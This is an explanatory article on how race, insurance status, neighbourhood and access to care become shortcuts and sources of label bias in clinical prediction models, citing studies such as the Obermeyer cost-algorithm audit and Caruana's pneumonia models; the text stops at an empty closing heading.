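# Race, Insurance Status and Neighbourhood as Shortcuts in Clinical Prediction Models

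## What are shortcuts and proxies in a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical formula or machine-learning system that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have or will develop a disease. Doctors and health systems use the estimate to help decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely. Developers build these models from past records, so a model learns whatever was associated with the outcome in those records, which can include how patients pay for care, their recorded race and where they live. Some of these associations reflect disease and others reflect who gets to see a doctor, but developers often cannot tell which from the records alone.

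In the United States, about 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with some insurance, according to an estimate used in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024). Suppose that 10 in every 100 people have diabetes, whether or not they are insured. Then 8.4 of every 100 insured people will have a recorded diagnosis, but only 7.1 of every 100 uninsured people will. A model that learns from recorded diagnoses and uses insurance status as an input will reproduce this gap and give uninsured people lower risk scores, even though they are just as likely to have diabetes. The paper checked this against a national health survey that measured blood sugar and also asked people about past diagnoses. Models trained on the diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and adding insurance status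 made their predictions of actual diabetes worse, to the disadvantage of the uninsured. The same would happen to people on public insurance wherever doctors diagnose them less often than equally ill people with private insurance.

Insurance status is a *proxy* here for access to a doctor, meaning that it stands in for access because the two are correlated. The rule "uninsured, therefore lower risk" looks like a *shortcut*, a rule that works in the training data through a correlation other than the intended medical signal. Whether it counts as one depends on the definition.

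### Scores, thresholds and errors

A clinical prediction model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the *label*, from inputs such as age, laboratory values or a scan. Its output is a risk score, which becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Advanced surgery is commonly recommended when that probability is 10% or above. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour, which makes sense only if the benefit of a needed operation is nine times the harm of an unneeded one. Setting the threshold therefore requires medical judgement and cannot be left to a statistic.

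Ten imaginary patients are enough to define the usual error measures. Four are ill, with scores of 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Six are healthy, with scores of 60%, 40%, 30%, 15%, 15% and 10%. The threshold is 45%.

- The *true-positive rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of ill patients above the threshold: three of four, or 75%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy patients above it: one of six, or 17%.
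- The *AUC* is the chance that a random ill patient outscores a random healthy one. There are 24 such pairs, and the ill patient has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- *Calibration* is agreement between predicted risk and the rate at which the outcome occurs. The ten scores add up to four expected cases and there are four, so this model is right on average. Stricter checks compare the two at each level of risk.

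A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If every score were divided by ten, the AUC would stay at 0.83 because the ranking would be the same, but the model would predict 0.4 cases and nobody would reach the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX. If all its probabilities were a hundred times smaller, its AUC would not change, but women at extreme risk of cancer would be advised against advanced surgery.

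Averages also hide differences between groups. Suppose the ill patients with scores of 90% and 70% have insurance and the ill patients with 50% and 20% do not. The true-positive rate is then 100% for the insured and 50% for the uninsured. This difference is a *subgroup gap*, and the error behind it, calling an ill patient healthy, is *underdiagnosis*. The overall AUC does not show the gap. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) reports a similar result for a model of new type 2 diabetes built from US records. AUC did not differ significantly between patients with and without trouble getting care, yet the model caught 66% of new recorded cases among patients with standard care and 57% among those who had delayed care.

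### Race, insurance and neighbourhood as data

US medical records usually record a patient's race as a checked box on a form. Many health systems take their categories from the list that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets federal statistical standards, keeps for government data. OMB (2024) describes the categories as "sociopolitical constructs" and says they are not an attempt to define race biologically or genetically.

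Both the official race categories and the way people are assigned to them have changed. The 1977 version had four races and a separate Hispanic category, and classified people of mixed background by how their community saw them (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 1997 revision emphasised self-identification. A 2024 revision merges race and ethnicity into one question and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category, and OMB gives federal agencies until March 2029 to comply. OMB (2026) has postponed the deadline for agencies' action plans to March 2027, and in May 2026 the Census Bureau chose to keep the 1997 categories in its large annual survey, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*. If a model is trained on many years of records, the meaning of the race column may therefore vary across its training data.

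Genetic ancestry is an estimate, made from a person's DNA, of the populations they descend from, and it matches recorded race only loosely. *Subcontinental Genetic Diversity in the All of Us Research Program* compared the self-reported categories of 230,016 Americans with their genomes and found gradients of diversity within each category, rather than the clusters that discrete races would have produced. Among people who identified as "Hispanic or Latino", the mixtures of African, Native American and European ancestry covered much of the possible range. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) uses sickle cell disease as an example. People in various racial categories carry the sickle cell trait, which protects against malaria and follows its global distribution, although Americans stereotype sickle cell as a Black disease.

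The Academies' committee concluded that race is no substitute for unmeasured biological traits. Race can still predict illness in a dataset, because poverty and discrimination affect health and are more common in some racial groups than others. Race is an awkward proxy because the same column may stand in for income, skin pigment, ancestry or the way a clinic treats people, and a model can use it to make predictions without distinguishing among them.

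In the United States, most working-age people have private insurance, typically through an employer. Medicaid, which the federal and state governments fund jointly, covers people on low incomes, as *Predicting Hospital Readmission in Medicaid Patients with Heart Failure* describes. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, and some people have no insurance. Researchers often use insurance type as a rough measure of social position. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* does so, calling it an "imperfect proxy" and pointing to the low incomes of many Medicaid patients. Medicare covers older people of any income, so a "publicly insured" category that combines Medicare with Medicaid can be misleading. *Peeking into a black box*, an audit of a model that predicts death in hospital, found worse predictions for Medicaid patients than for privately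 insured patients, and severe underestimates of risk for Medicare patients. Medicare patients are much older and die in hospital more often, so age could explain the Medicare result.

Researchers usually measure neighbourhoods with a *deprivation index*, a score for an area built from census measures such as income, education and housing. They give every patient the score of the area they live in, so a rich patient in a poor district gets the district's score. They then compare patients across fifths or thirds of the scale. *Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*, for instance, compares thirds of a US index alongside race, language and insurance type.

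### Three definitions of a shortcut

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it results from chance or a third variable rather than a causal link. Machine-learning researchers rarely apply that test because their data seldom allow it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the literature and found four other grounds for objecting to a correlation: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not carry over to new data, a human would not use it, or it does social harm. A correlation can be objectionable on one of these grounds but not the others, which largely explains why definitions of a shortcut disagree.

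*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under *distribution shift*, when the new data differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did very well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned location and ignored shape. The paper's medical example is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the detector made decent predictions until it was given scans from new hospitals.

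A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic, such as age, sex or race, for which unequal treatment is a concern, but it may also be medically relevant. Breast cancer, for example, is more common in women, so a model that ignores sex could perform worse. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a shortcut as an effect of the attribute that affects fairness without considerably improving performance. The paper measures fairness by differences in true-positive and false-positive rates between groups, and lets the user decide how much improvement is "considerable".

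Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, defines a shortcut more narrowly. A model uses a shortcut when it benefits from age (*a*) and sex (*s*) only because they change the probability of the disease label (*y*) in the sample, so that p(*y* | *a*, *s*) ≠ p(*y*). Matching each ill patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age should remove that benefit. If some benefit remains, the disease itself changes the image in the way that ageing or sex does. Sharma calls this an *overlap* and regards it as sound biology.

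Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, shows why the distinction is hard to draw. It becomes far more common with age, and both ageing and glaucoma alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Suppose the odds of glaucoma are truly three times as high at 75 as at 50. A model that triples the odds for a 75-year-old is then using a real risk factor. But suppose the researchers recruited mostly young healthy volunteers for the training set, so that the odds in it are ten times as high at 75 as at 50. (PAPILA, one of the public image sets that Sharma used, has healthy subjects who are younger than its patients.) The model will learn the factor of ten, and a healthy 75-year-old in an ordinary clinic will get odds more than three times too high. Although age is a real risk factor, part of the model's reliance on it is an artefact of recruitment.

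Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, only the excess over the true factor of three is a shortcut, since the true factor should hold in the next clinic. Under Brown's definition, the factor of three is acceptable if it improves accuracy enough, even if it causes more false alarms among healthy older people. Under Sharma's definition, the whole factor of ten is a shortcut, because pairing patients by age removes the real association along with the artificial one. Sharma's definition is therefore useful for identifying where a gain comes from, but it seems too strict for judging whether using age is wrong.

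As usually applied, all three definitions assume that the labels are correct, which is a problem for the diabetes model from the start of this section. Its insurance rule would pass a test at any other American hospital where the uninsured also go undiagnosed, because the test labels would miss the same diagnoses. Under Brown's definition, the rule could also count as a useful predictor, since insurance status does help to predict *recorded* diabetes. Pairing patients by insurance status would remove the gain in accuracy from the rule, but it would not reveal that the uninsured are sicker than their records show.

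### How an attribute gets into a model

Race and insurance status enter a model most directly as input columns. Deleting such a column sometimes improves predictions, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a condition under which it does. Let *Y* be the true outcome, *Y′* the recorded label, *Z* the attribute and *X* the other inputs. Suppose that, among people with the same *X*, *Z* correlates with *Y* and *Y′* in opposite directions, or correlates with *Y′* but not with *Y*. Then, if predictions of *Y′* are linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out gives a smaller mean squared error on *Y*, even though it gives a larger one on *Y′*. For example, uninsured people have fewer recorded diabetes diagnoses. If they are at least as likely to have diabetes as otherwise similar insured people, insurance status should be left out of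 the model.

A better repair is possible where outside information exists. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* kept insurance status and used it to model diagnosis, assuming that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they are diagnosed. The corrected model predicted measured diabetes better than the ordinary models with or without the insurance column. It depended on independent estimates of how many cases doctors miss, which diagnosis records cannot provide. Still, the result suggests that using a sensitive attribute is not always a fault.

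A model can also infer an attribute from other data, in which case deleting the column does not remove it. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *“Shortcuts” Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, note that AI systems can detect age, sex and race in medical images, and warn that this may bias results even when nobody enters those facts. *Encoding* means that a model's internal features contain enough information to recover the attribute, and *use* means that its prediction depends on that information. Brown and colleagues stress that encoding does not establish use. In their chest X-ray experiments, models with similar amounts of age information ranged from almost perfectly fair to very unfair, depending on the training data.

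The remaining route is the label. Random errors in a label are mostly a minor problem, but *label bias*, where the recorded outcome differs from the true one by different amounts in different groups, makes the model learn something false about those groups. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* finds this risk in four models that predict hospital readmission, because readmission depends on insurance, access to care and willingness to seek it, as well as on need. Patients who have trouble getting into hospital will therefore appear to need less care.

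To measure label bias, researchers need a dataset in which everyone had the test, whether or not a doctor ordered it. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used 186,449 participants in UK Biobank, a volunteer cohort whose blood was tested at enrolment. Of the participants with blood values in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of the condition. The equivalent figures were 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal value is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may reasonably decide not to act on a borderline result. When the researchers trained models to find unrecorded cases, those trained on recorded diagnoses found about a quarter fewer than those trained on the blood tests.

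The social pattern for anaemia was the opposite of the one for diabetes in the United States. Among people whose anaemia was unrecorded at enrolment, the share who had it recorded within five years was 11 percentage points higher in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived, and 14 points higher in non-white than in white participants. Severity did not explain either difference. A model trained on these records to predict anaemia would tend to underestimate risk most for affluent and white patients.

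## How do access to care and environmental exposure get into a model's predictions?

Poverty can push a model's predictions in either direction, as the opposite patterns for diabetes and anaemia show. Working out which way a model will err requires knowing how social position got into its training data. Social position can affect who falls ill, who gets tested, who receives a diagnosis, how treatment turns out and whose records a hospital holds.

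*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) sorts these effects in medical imaging into three kinds. In a *prevalence disparity*, the disease is more common in one group's data than in another's. In a *presentation disparity*, the same disease looks different in different groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that doctors diagnose later, so its X-rays show more severe disease. In an *annotation disparity*, people label similar scans differently depending on the patient's group.

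Each of the three disparities violates the same condition. Let *X*<sub>Z</sub> be the features of a scan that the disease causes, *X*<sub>A</sub> the features that reveal the patient's group, and *Y* the label. The condition is P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>, *X*<sub>A</sub>) = P(*Y* | *X*<sub>Z</sub>). When it holds, the group features add nothing to the prediction, so a well-trained model does not need them.

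To decide whether a model should use the group features, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining it running in an unbiased setting and asking whether the link would still exist. Age would still predict Alzheimer's disease, so a model should use it, but it should ignore a link that comes from an old labelling habit, because that link would disappear. Their examples only illustrate the test, so evidence that such links occur in practice has to come from elsewhere.

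### Access decides who has a diagnosis

Suppose 1,000 publicly insured and 1,000 privately insured people have the same symptoms, and 200 in each group are ill. Doctors have diagnosed 120 of the ill people in the publicly insured group and 180 in the privately insured group. Developers train a model on these diagnoses and include insurance as an input. Since the symptoms are the same, the model predicts a 12% probability of diagnosis for everyone with public insurance and 18% for everyone with private insurance.

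If a health system refers everyone with a predicted risk above 15% to a specialist, it will refer all of the privately insured and none of the publicly insured, so it will miss the 80 publicly insured patients who are ill but undiagnosed. The model is still perfectly calibrated to the records, because 12% of the publicly insured and 18% of the privately insured have a recorded diagnosis. Compared with actual disease rates, its predictions are 8 percentage points too low for the publicly insured and 2 points too low for the privately insured.

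The developers might respond by removing insurance status from the model's inputs but keeping the patient's clinic. Suppose 90% of publicly insured patients go to clinic A, 90% of privately insured patients go to clinic B, and the chance of a diagnosis still depends only on insurance.

| | Publicly insured | Privately insured | Recorded diagnoses | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 900 | 100 | 108 + 18 = 126 | 12.6% |
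| Clinic B | 100 | 900 | 12 + 162 = 174 | 17.4% |

The average prediction is now 13.1% for the publicly insured and 16.9% for the privately insured, so nearly two-thirds of the original gap remains. At a threshold of 15%, the health system refers everyone at clinic B, and therefore 90% of the privately insured and 10% of the publicly insured.

If no input distinguished the groups, the model would predict 15% for everyone, which is still too low, but equally so for both groups. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) prove a general version of this in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*. They consider labels that come from tests doctors chose to order, with untested patients counted as healthy, and define *undertesting* as a lower chance of getting a test at the same level of risk. If two groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk for given inputs, undertesting one of them causes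 no difference in AUC between them, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. A difference can appear if the distribution of inputs differs between the groups or the inputs predict the disease differently in each. Chang and colleagues think real patient groups are unlikely to be identical in both respects.

The paper also describes the risk of a feedback loop. If the specialist in the example finds all 200 ill people among the privately insured, the next set of records will contain 200 diagnoses for them and still only 120 for the publicly insured. A model retrained on those records would predict 20% and 12%, widening the gap from 6 percentage points to 8. Healthcare cost can be a biased label for the same reason, since people who cannot get care are not billed for it.

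Diagnosis labels can change quickly when insurance law changes. Under the Affordable Care Act, some US states opened Medicaid to more people on low incomes in 2014 and others did not. KFF Health News' *Diabetes Care Improves For Low-Income Patients With Medicaid Expansion, Study Finds* reports that the number of Medicaid enrollees with newly identified diabetes rose by 23% in the first half of that year in the states that expanded, compared with 0.4% in the rest. Expansion also brought more people into Medicaid, so the higher count does not prove that doctors became better at finding diabetes. But patients in the expansion states also had slightly milder disease at diagnosis, which fits with earlier testing. The Hospitalist's *Data needed on Medicaid expansion effect on outcomes* gives their average HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, as 7.96%, against 8.14% elsewhere.

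A model trained on 2013 records would have learned how often doctors diagnosed diabetes in Medicaid patients under the old rules. Its predictions might have stayed accurate at another hospital in the same state, or in a state with similar rules, but not after the expansion.

Waiting for later diagnoses does not reliably fill the gaps in patients' records. Jeong and colleagues followed UK Biobank participants whose blood tests had pointed to a disease that was missing from their records. Within five years, doctors had recorded the condition in 81% of those with diabetes-range values, but in only 55% of those with poor kidney function and 31% of those with anaemia. They also compared anaemia models trained on different labels. Choosing the model that best predicted later diagnoses would have meant choosing the one that was worst at finding people whose haemoglobin was already low.

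### Treatment changes the outcome

A death is much harder to miss than a case of diabetes, but the risk of dying depends on the care a patient gets. Suppose again that each group has 200 ill people. If 20% of them die in the privately insured group, and 30% die in the publicly insured group because their treatment starts later, there will be 40 deaths in the first group and 60 in the second. A model trained to predict death would give the privately insured a risk of 4% and the publicly insured a risk of 6%. The publicly insured, who had the lower predicted risk in the diagnosis model, now have the higher one, although nothing about their disease or symptoms has changed.

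Unlike the 12% in the earlier example, the 6% is accurate as long as care stays as it is. Whether it helps or harms patients depends on the decision it is used for. A health system that offers extra nursing to high scorers would reach publicly insured patients first, but one that withholds major surgery from people with poor prospects would deny it to these patients because of the poor care they already receive. The prediction would remain accurate at other hospitals where publicly insured patients face similar delays. If a reform gave both groups equally prompt treatment, the 6% would become too high.

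Unusually good care can skew a model's predictions in the opposite direction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an American project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and the others treated as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia.

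The rule was true of the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. Another reason for their lower death rate, given in slides for a talk (Caruana, 2017), is that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

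The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma rule, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They could probably have repaired the neural networks too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar rules that nobody had noticed. They gave pregnancy as a hypothetical example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive aggressive treatment.

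Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate but still readable model on one of the old datasets, of 14,199 patients. It learned the asthma rule again, and it also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it.

The asthma rule would pass a test at any hospital that treats asthmatic patients in the same way. But its predictions would become wrong if a hospital sent asthmatic patients home because of their low scores, since those patients would lose the care that made the scores low.

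### Access decides who gets tested, and when

Doctors' decisions shape a model's inputs as well as its labels. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later. For each type of laboratory test, they compared how well survival was predicted by the result and by the test's timing: the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same type. For 174 types of test, the result or the timing improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

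The hour of a white blood cell test reflects a doctor's judgement that something is wrong, because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Among patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when their counts were abnormal, at 93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones. Similarly, patients with a normal count less than a day after their last test had worse survival than patients with an abnormal count a year or more after their last test.

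For most tests, simply having the test was associated with a higher risk of death. The 22 exceptions included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at these hospitals typically order at routine check-ups. A model could treat a cholesterol test as a sign of good health, and on average it would be right. But the test is also a sign of having a regular doctor, so the model would give someone who can't get a check-up a higher risk score than an equally healthy person who can.

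Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time, rather than aiming for a good survival model. Timing might therefore add much less to a model that also included a patient's diagnoses and drugs. They also caution that models like theirs might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied, because other hospitals organise care differently.

A missing test can also affect a prediction. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that the model assigned a lower risk to patients without a measurement of blood urea nitrogen, which rises with kidney damage and some other conditions. Doctors had probably skipped the test for patients who looked healthy. The model would have lowered the predicted risk by the same amount for a patient who missed the test for another reason, such as cost. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the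 Emergency Department* bases its predictions only on which tests doctors ordered, without results, vital signs or demographic data. According to the paper, this can work because the orders reflect the doctor's reasoning.

If that reasoning varies with a patient's race, the inputs will vary too. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at two teaching hospitals, in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired visits by patients with the same age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. In Boston, 63.0% of White patients and 61.3% of Black patients got a complete blood count. Blood cultures, which detect infections in the blood, were also slightly more common for White patients (10.3%) than for Black patients (9.5%). But doctors measured troponin, a marker of heart damage,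 more often in Black patients (19.3%) than in White patients (17.2%).

These differences are small. They were much larger before matching, when the gap in blood counts was 9 points. It is unclear which group got the right amount of testing, since some of the extra tests may have been unnecessary. Still, a model that counts patients without a blood culture as free of infection would slightly underestimate risk in Black patients.

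The differences were almost the same size in both cities, so a developer who trained a model in Boston and checked it in Ann Arbor would probably not notice the problem. Racial differences in testing may be common to many hospitals, unlike a habit such as early-morning blood tests, which may be specific to one.

### Pollution, lead and poor housing cause disease

Some correlations between poverty and illness exist because poor people are exposed to more of what makes people ill. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from a local river without treating it to limit corrosion. Lead from old pipes got into the tap water, and more of the city's children had high blood lead levels. A model that predicted a higher risk of lead poisoning for these children would have been right, whichever hospital treated them. The same prediction would have been wrong for children in a city with newer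 pipes, and it would become outdated in Flint as the city replaced its old pipes.

Developers seldom have measurements of environmental exposure. They have a patient's address, insurance type or race, each of which is a rough guide to what the patient has drunk or breathed. This also makes a difference in lung function between racial groups hard to interpret, because it may partly reflect the air people grew up breathing.

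Environmental exposure is an awkward case for the test that Jones and colleagues propose. Lead pipes and busy roads are more common in poor districts. In a fair enough imaginary city, the link between poverty and lead poisoning would disappear, so the test would seem to require the model to ignore it. But the child in the clinic has already been exposed. In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) want to keep every genuine difference in risk, "whether biological, social, or otherwise", and remove only the differences that come from unequal testing. This seems the better rule for deciding whom to test or treat.

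The effects of exposure and poor access on recorded diagnoses can also cancel out. In a variant of the earlier example, pollution makes 300 of the 1,000 publicly insured people ill, while 200 of the 1,000 privately insured are ill as before. Doctors diagnose 60% of the ill people in the first group and 90% in the second, so the records contain 180 diagnoses for each. A model trained on these records will predict 18% for everyone, and an auditor will find no difference by insurance. Yet 120 ill people with public insurance have no diagnosis, compared with 20 with private insurance. The difference in risk would appear in the records only if access improved.

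### Referral decides who is in the data at all

Hospital records cover only the people who reached the hospital. In the original example, 200 people in each group are ill. A specialist hospital might see 500 of the privately insured, of whom 150 are ill. Publicly insured people find it harder to get a referral, so the hospital might see only 100 of them, mostly severe cases, of whom 60 are ill. A model trained on the hospital's records would learn a risk of 30% for private insurance and 60% for public insurance, although the disease is equally common in both groups. Poor access therefore makes the publicly insured look sicker in this case, whereas it made them look healthier in the diagnosis records.

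This correlation might hold at another specialist hospital with similar referral rules, but it would fail in a general practice, where patients arrive without a referral. It would also change whenever the referral rules changed. Jones and colleagues describe a comparable problem with models that assess skin lesions. The training images come from people who could get to a dermatology clinic, so unequal access can distort how common cancer appears to be in each racial group.

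Late referral also affects what a model learns about the disease. If doctors in one area send patients for ultrasound only when their disease is advanced, the training data will contain few early cases from that area, and the model may not recognise them. Jones and colleagues think it is unclear whether any method other than collecting better data can correct this in general.

Researchers can make the selection worse by keeping only patients with plenty of data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia, grouped by the score anaesthetists use to grade general health. Severely ill patients, in the fourth class, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients, in the first. Requiring many laboratory results therefore favours sick people. It could also exclude people who are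 ill but rarely see a doctor.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, deliberately skewed training data so that a chosen attribute, such as sex, matched the diagnosis perfectly. They trained networks on these data to detect heart failure in patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. When the attribute was sex, the network's AUC was 0.66 on patients for whom sex and heart failure were unrelated, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on balanced data. In two large public X-ray collections, where the task was to detect pneumonia, the same kind of skew reduced the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63.

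Skew by race or by Medicaid insurance also reduced accuracy, though the apparent insurance shortcut may depend on age. A network could identify Medicaid patients from their X-rays with an AUC of 0.70, but the patient's age alone did equally well. Jabbour and colleagues therefore suspect that the network was using signs of age, such as bone density.

No real hospital has data as skewed as this, so the experiments show what networks can learn but not how much harm ordinary skew does. Jabbour and colleagues also note that skew can be useful when it holds everywhere, as the link between age and pneumonia does.

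One simple remedy is to train a network to detect pneumonia in unskewed data, then freeze all but its last layer and retrain that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. When the training set was skewed by age, this raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.84. The test set had only 111 patients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The remedy also requires a related task with unskewed data, and it does not correct wrong labels.

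### Different causes can produce the same records

The records in the first example contain 120 diagnoses among the publicly insured and 180 among the privately insured. One explanation is that 200 people in each group are ill and doctors miss more of those with public insurance. Another is that only the 120 and 180 people diagnosed are ill. The model's predictions, its calibration and its AUC on the recorded labels are identical in both cases. The predictions would be right in the second case, but in the first, using them would deny referrals to people who need them.

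Jones and colleagues argue that for any dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit equally well but call for different treatment of the model. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) conclude in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that it is difficult even to assess whether a model is biased without knowing or assuming how the dataset is biased.

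Additional data can sometimes show whether a disease is rare in a group or doctors are missing cases. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use negative test results and the stage of disease at diagnosis. If the disease is rare in the group, doctors will test its members as often as anyone else at the same stage of disease but find fewer cases. If doctors are missing cases, the group will have fewer tests, and more of its diagnoses will come at a late stage.

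The method assumes that each person has no disease, early disease or late disease, and never returns to an earlier stage. The stage is hidden except when a test reveals it. From the sequence of tests, the method estimates how quickly people develop the disease and how often doctors test each group at each stage. It then estimates the probability that each undiagnosed person in the undertested group would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested them as often as the better-monitored group. It uses these probabilities to fill in missing diagnoses, then trains an ordinary prediction model on the completed data.

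In simulations, where the researchers knew the true number of cases, an uncorrected model predicted too little disease in the undertested group, with 1.34 actual cases for every one predicted. The correction brought this ratio to 1.02. The researchers then applied the method to chronic kidney disease in British health records. The undertested group here was people without diabetes, because having diabetes raised the odds of a urine test for kidney damage in any six months about tenfold. The correction lowered the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. This is weaker evidence than the simulations because the number of cases was itself an estimate of how many people doctors would have diagnosed with more testing.

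The method also assumes that people with late-stage disease get tested at the same rate in every group, because their symptoms are too severe to ignore. All the simulated scenarios kept this assumption. It is plausible for people with and without diabetes in Britain, where care is mostly free. In the United States, an uninsured person may put off seeing a doctor even with severe symptoms, and the method would then probably count some people with undiagnosed disease as healthy.

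## What have audits of healthcare algorithms in use found?

Health systems often buy prediction models from companies that keep the details secret, so outside researchers can measure a model's errors but can only guess at their cause. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had the inputs, scores and label of one widely used commercial algorithm, along with the medical records of the people it scored. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The researchers traced this to the label. The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, and American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients.

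### Who gets a place in the programme

Health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so places are limited. Similar tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates.

The hospital in the audit automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's doctor background from the records and asked whether the programme would help.

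The audit covered primary care patients enrolled in the hospital's risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. Under such a contract, a hospital bears part of the loss if its patients cost more than expected. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare, so the results may not extend to people on Medicaid or without insurance.

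The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of need. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but the developers had deliberately excluded race.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The algorithm was close to fair when judged on costs, the outcome its developers had chosen. Its scores were well calibrated for costs in both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

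Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same algorithmic risk score. They measured illness by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

That count depends on recorded diagnoses, which may be less complete for Black patients. They made fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap would be larger. The researchers therefore also compared laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and HbA1c 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier trials and long-term studies link gaps of this size to differences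 in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

The algorithm could predict costs accurately and still misjudge illness because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. They cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more of it went to emergency visits and dialysis.

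Comparing only average costs and scores would have hidden the problem. Black patients in the sample cost more than White patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, and their average score was slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th. But they also had more active conditions, an average of 1.9 against 1.2, and their scores were not as much higher as this difference in illness would justify.

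Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues take two explanations from earlier research. Poverty makes care harder to use, even for insured patients, because of transport, working hours and child care. Race may also have a direct effect through discrimination, mistrust or poor communication between doctor and patient. In one randomised trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The audit did not measure how much each cause contributes.

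### What a different label would change

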